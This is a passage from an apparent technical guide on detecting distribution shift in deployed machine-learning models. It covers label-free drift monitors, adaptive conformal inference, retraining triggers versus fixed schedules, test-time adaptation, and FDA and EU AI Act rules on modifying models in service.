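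A monitor that receives only photographs, or anything computed from them, gets the same data in both months, so if its chance of a false alarm in February is 5%, its chance of raising an alarm in March is also 5%. This applies to KS, MMD, SafeML, error predictors and model disagreement, and a better algorithm can't change it.

The condition behind the error predictor doesn't help here because it protects against false alarms but not missed alarms. Prediction-powered monitoring can detect the switch. The large network would keep giving the old answers, but the true labels would reveal both its mistakes and the classifier's.

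### Choosing by delay, volume and cost

When labels arrive within hours or days, the team can test the error rate directly and use the data tests to find the cause. When the delay is long, a label-free monitor is worth having despite its assumptions. For example, a lender that makes 1,000 decisions a day and learns the outcomes after 90 days will have made 90,000 decisions before the first outcome arrives. If the error rate rose from 5% to 20% on the first day, that is 13,500 extra errors. The monitor's alarm can prompt the team to pay for a quick expert review of, say, 200 random cases, which measures an error rate of 20% to within about six percentage points. The team should also keep labelling a small random sample when there are no alarms, since nothing else will catch a change like the switch to kilometres.

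The number of cases affects which tests are usable. A clinic with 20 patients a day may find it simplest to label every case, since data tests on such small batches miss most changes, and PSI with its usual threshold would raise alarms constantly. In a service with a million cases a day, almost any data test will find a statistically significant change every day, so the team needs to set a minimum distance that it considers important. It can do this by running the test on past months in which the model is known to have worked well. High volume also makes label-free harm tests more attractive, because they detect harm after a certain number of cases, which a busy service reaches sooner.

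If missing a decline would do serious harm, the team should choose a small tolerance and label more cases. Allowing more false alarms only moderately reduces the labelling needed. In the gambler example with a 20% error rate, cutting the false alarm probability from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of labelled photographs needed from about 120 to a little over 200. A team that finds false alarms disruptive can therefore make them much rarer if it accepts a moderate delay in detection. The team should decide separately whether an alarm leads to retraining.

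Serious errors also need their own test, because they can increase sharply with little effect on the average. If stop signs make up 1% of photographs and their error rate rises from 5% to 50%, the overall error rate goes up by less than half a point, well within a five-point tolerance. A separate test for stop signs would detect this if the team labels enough of them and divides the allowed false alarm rate between the two tests. A single misread stop sign could kill someone before even a fast test on the stream detects the problem, so the car also needs a check on each prediction.

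## Responding to an alarm and updating the model

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not how to respond. Retraining replaces a model that the team has tested with one that it hasn't, so it makes sense to try less invasive responses first. The table lists the responses from least to most invasive.

| Response | What it can repair | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data pipeline | Faults that look like shift | Any real change in the world |
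| Pass cases to a person | Any shift that people can handle | The model itself |
| Reset a threshold | A changed false alarm rate or coverage | Scores that rank cases badly |
| Recalibrate | Label shift, or probabilities that are all too high or too low | A lost ability to tell cases apart |
| Adapt on unlabelled data | Some covariate shift, such as fog | Concept shift and unknown classes |
| Retrain on new labelled data | All of these shifts, given enough labels | Shifts too recent to have labels |

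Checking the pipeline comes first because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, wrong formats, missing values and software bugs can also make predictions worse. Suppose a camera update swaps the red and blue channels of every photograph, and the drift monitor raises an alarm. Retraining on the swapped photographs seems to fix the problem, but the new model fails once someone corrects the camera software.

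A team can correct for label shift exactly if the model's probabilities were right before the shift. Suppose stop signs made up 10% of the training photographs but make up 2% of photographs taken at night. The team multiplies the probability of "stop" by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 and that of every other sign by 0.98/0.90 = 1.09, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A photograph that had a 50% probability of "stop" now has about 16%.

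Some concept shifts are just as easy to repair. When the country in the earlier example switches from miles to kilometres per hour, the classifier still recognises the number on each sign, so the team only has to change the unit attached to its output.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* followed a model that was not updated from 2019 to 2024. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799, and its calibration error rose from 2.73 to 10.6 because the model increasingly underestimated the risk of the patients most likely to be admitted. Recalibration could probably have removed much of the calibration error but not reversed the fall in AUROC. With weekly retraining, AUROC in 2024 was 0.838 and the calibration error was 1.78.

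### Adjusting the threshold after every label

Split conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, restore a weaker one by adjusting the threshold after each prediction. Their method keeps a working error level αₜ, which sets the threshold for the next prediction set, and updates it with

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

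where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it.

With a target miss rate of 10% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. The level therefore holds steady when hits outnumber misses nine to one. Suppose fog arrives and 6 of the next 20 sets miss. The level falls by 6 × 0.009 and rises by 14 × 0.001, which takes it from 0.10 to 0.06. The method now uses the threshold for 94% coverage on its calibration data, so the sets get larger and misses become rarer.

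The guarantee covers the average miss rate over a long run. After T predictions, the average differs from 10% by at most 0.91/(0.01 × T), which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 points after 10,000. The bound holds however the data change. If the working level falls below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, while a level above 1 gives an empty set, which always misses. The level therefore stays between −0.01 and 1.01, which is possible only if the average miss rate approaches 10% in the long run.

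*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream, so it gives no assurance about the next photograph. Nine sets that list every sign, followed by one empty set, would satisfy it but be useless.

In practice, the method did much better than this worst case. When Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, with a step of 0.005, coverage stayed near 90%. With a fixed level, coverage for one stock, Fannie Mae, fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. A larger step reacts faster but makes the sizes of the prediction sets vary more.

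The method also needs the true label after every prediction, which is easier to get for stock prices than for traffic signs. Gibbs and Candès left delayed and batched labels as open problems. A car maker could update the level using only a random sample of labelled photographs, but the guarantee would then cover only that sample.

### Turning a drift signal into a decision to retrain

Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, convert drift into a score that tells an operator when to retrain. They call it expected utility. One of their two detectors works as follows:

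1. The deployed model labels a new batch of data, and the detector keeps only the answers with at least 90% confidence.
2. A small second model trains on the original labelled data for five rounds. The detector records its F1 score, averaged over the classes, after each round.
3. The second model then trains on the newly labelled cases for five more rounds, and the detector records F1 again.
4. The score U is the average absolute gap between the two series. If it is above 0.5, the detector recommends retraining.

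If F1 is 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93 on the original data and 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 on the new data, U is 0.54 and the detector recommends retraining. Despite its name, the score includes neither the cost nor the benefit of retraining, so an operator has to allow for them by moving the threshold.

On data for locating devices by radio signal strength, this detector caught 8 of 10 drifted batches, with no false alarms among 20 others. The best of the older detectors caught 7, with 3 false alarms. On data about faulty wireless links, the new detector caught all 5 drifted batches, with no false alarms among 3 others. All the drift came from new classes. The study didn't test retraining after an alarm, so it doesn't show whether that works better than retraining on a schedule.

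The team can also use a drift signal to weight the training data. It trains a classifier to tell old photographs from an equal number of new ones, then gives each old photograph the weight p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that it is new. An old photograph taken at dusk might have p = 0.8 and get a weight of 4, while a sunny one with p = 0.2 gets 0.25. Retraining on the weighted photographs needs no new labels, but it works only for covariate shift, and only if the old data include some photographs like the new ones.

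### Triggers compared with fixed schedules

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed retraining schedule with two triggers in 3,933 simulated runs. One trigger retrained the model when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The other used ADWIN, a test that compares recent errors with older ones. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took effect after a delay. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the drift began, for models that did not change between retrainings.

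| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly outperformed the triggers under abrupt and gradual drift. The error threshold often reacted to noise, and when new models took effect quickly, it used all its allowed retrainings before the drift started. ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30% of its allowed retrainings under gradual drift. The triggers did better than the schedule when conditions switched back and forth, but the difference was not statistically significant.

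Updating the model after every labelled case mattered more than the choice of retraining policy. With these small updates, accuracy on the artificial data was about 77% under every policy, including never retraining. Dasari tested only a linear model with labels that arrived immediately, so the result may not hold for large networks or for loans that take months to default.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put a price on retraining instead of limiting the number of times. Their cost is

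C = α × (number of retrainings) + Σ (error rate in each period)

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose a lender pays $50,000 to retrain, loses $100 per error and makes 10,000 decisions a month. Then α = 50,000/(100 × 10,000) = 0.05, so a new model that lowers the error rate by one percentage point pays for itself after five months.

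Their method forecasts the error rates of the current model and of possible future ones, then retrains if the forecasts imply a lower cost. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. An ADWIN trigger also had a lower cost than a tuned schedule on six of the seven, which seems to contradict Dasari. But several of the gaps were small, and this version of ADWIN tested the distribution of labels instead of errors. There was also no hard limit on retrainings, so an early false alarm could not use up those needed later.

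Other comparisons don't settle whether triggered retraining is better than scheduled retraining. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), the two gave comparable accuracy for malware classifiers. Valli and Ji (2026) report in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* that a learned trigger achieved an F1 of 0.21 for predicting flight delays, compared with 0.17 for a fixed schedule, with far fewer updates. But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 of about 0.30, higher than either method.

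A fixed schedule is therefore a sensible default, with alarms for sudden changes between updates. Retraining may not need to be frequent, since monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly in the paediatric study. The schedule should also allow for the time an update takes. In Dasari's simulation, a new model took 520 steps to go live, so a schedule of retraining every 500 steps skipped every other update.

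### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a model's weights in service, using only the inputs it receives. A common method, TENT, lowers the entropy of the model's predictions (−Σ p log p), a measure of uncertainty. Moving two probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 cuts the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33. Lowering entropy can help a classifier adjust to fog, but the entropy falls just as much when the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

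Such errors can build up over time until the model gives the same few answers to every input, which researchers call model collapse. One remedy is to restore the original weights every 1,000 steps or so. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that resets at fixed intervals can come too early or too late, and that a full reset discards useful learning. Their method tracks how concentrated predictions are on a few classes, and resets when this concentration rises above its running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, and more of them when the concentration is higher. On the hardest version of a benchmark designed to cause collapse, they report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) runs two adapting models together and resets either one when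 a label-free signal suggests it has collapsed.

A reset limits the damage but doesn't show whether the error rate is acceptable. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the label-free harm test of Amoukou and colleagues to a model that keeps changing. The monitor uses the model's own uncertainty in place of a separate error predictor. On severely noisy images, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested, and it raised none on unchanged images. It also detected a collapse that the researchers caused by setting the learning rate too high.

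Uncertainty-based monitoring was less reliable for methods that adapt only the last layer. Under severe shift, uncertainty no longer separated errors from correct predictions well enough to trigger an alarm. A score based on distance from each class's typical features worked better. As with the original test, the guarantee assumes that false alarms don't become much more common.

Monitoring the same errors that guide the adaptation causes other problems. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasting models that look 96 steps ahead and adapt as the true values arrive. The monitor's guarantee requires independent errors, but consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values, so their errors are not independent. In a controlled test with no harmful change, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

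The monitor can also miss real changes. The adapting model adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal, while the frozen original's errors stayed high. Han and colleagues also found that, with realistic feedback delays, the adapting model forecast less accurately than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons. A team that uses adaptation should therefore run a frozen copy beside the adapting model to detect lasting changes and to check that adaptation is helping.

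### Old monitors on updated models

Any update can invalidate the monitor's threshold. Suppose a monitor flags predictions with less than 70% confidence, and adaptation raises the confidence of most wrong answers to 85%. The monitor would then miss those errors. Schirmer and colleagues therefore recalculate the threshold after each update by running 1,000 stored labelled cases through the new model. Those cases come from the original conditions, so the team should add recent ones when it can. It should also retest and refit the monitor, as it would after training on a monitor's score.

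When a model is retrained, its drift monitor also needs new reference data. If the team retrains a classifier on night photographs but the monitor still compares new inputs with the old daytime photographs, it will keep raising alarms about a change the new model can handle.

The baseline error rate should stay the same when the model is updated. If each of five updates raises a classifier's error rate by two percentage points, and the team resets the baseline every time, a test with a five-point tolerance may never raise an alarm, even though the error rate has risen by ten points. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by comparing every updated model's error rate with the original model's.

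### Outcomes that the model has changed

Retraining assumes that new labels show what would have happened without the model, but a useful model often changes what happens. Suppose a hospital model identifies 1,000 patients with a 40% risk of a dangerous infection. Doctors treat them all, and 100 become infected instead of 400. In the new data, these patients appear to have a 10% risk. A model retrained on these data would rate them as low-risk. If doctors then stopped treating them, infections would go back up to 400.

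The same effect causes false alarms in monitoring. The original model predicted a 40% risk and the observed rate was 10%, so a calibration test raises an alarm even though the model was right and the treatment worked. Recalibrating the model in response would do the same harm as retraining it.

The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when doctors admit more patients because the model predicts admission. A lender has a related problem, since it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

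The hospital has to record who received treatment and why, so that analysts can estimate each patient's risk without treatment. More data without these records won't solve the problem. Analysts can make the estimate only if some similar patients went untreated. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants its model would reject and give their outcomes extra weight in training. Randomly withholding treatment is much harder to justify, so a hospital may have to rely on records from before it introduced the model.

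### Rules for changing a model in service

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device can require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would make monthly retraining impractical. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows a manufacturer to get advance approval for a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI software, first issued in December 2024, asks for three parts:

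- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data and the acceptance criteria
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Retraining on data from recent patients could qualify if the plan describes it and the new model passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may still need a new submission.

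The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial. For systems that keep learning, Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into future inputs.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, following a written post-market monitoring plan. Article 73 also requires them to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner in the most serious cases. Neither article prescribes a particular statistical test.

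The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The lender therefore has until December 2027 to prepare its monitoring plan. Road vehicles fall largely under separate vehicle-approval rules, so the maker of the traffic-sign classifier has to look there for its duties.
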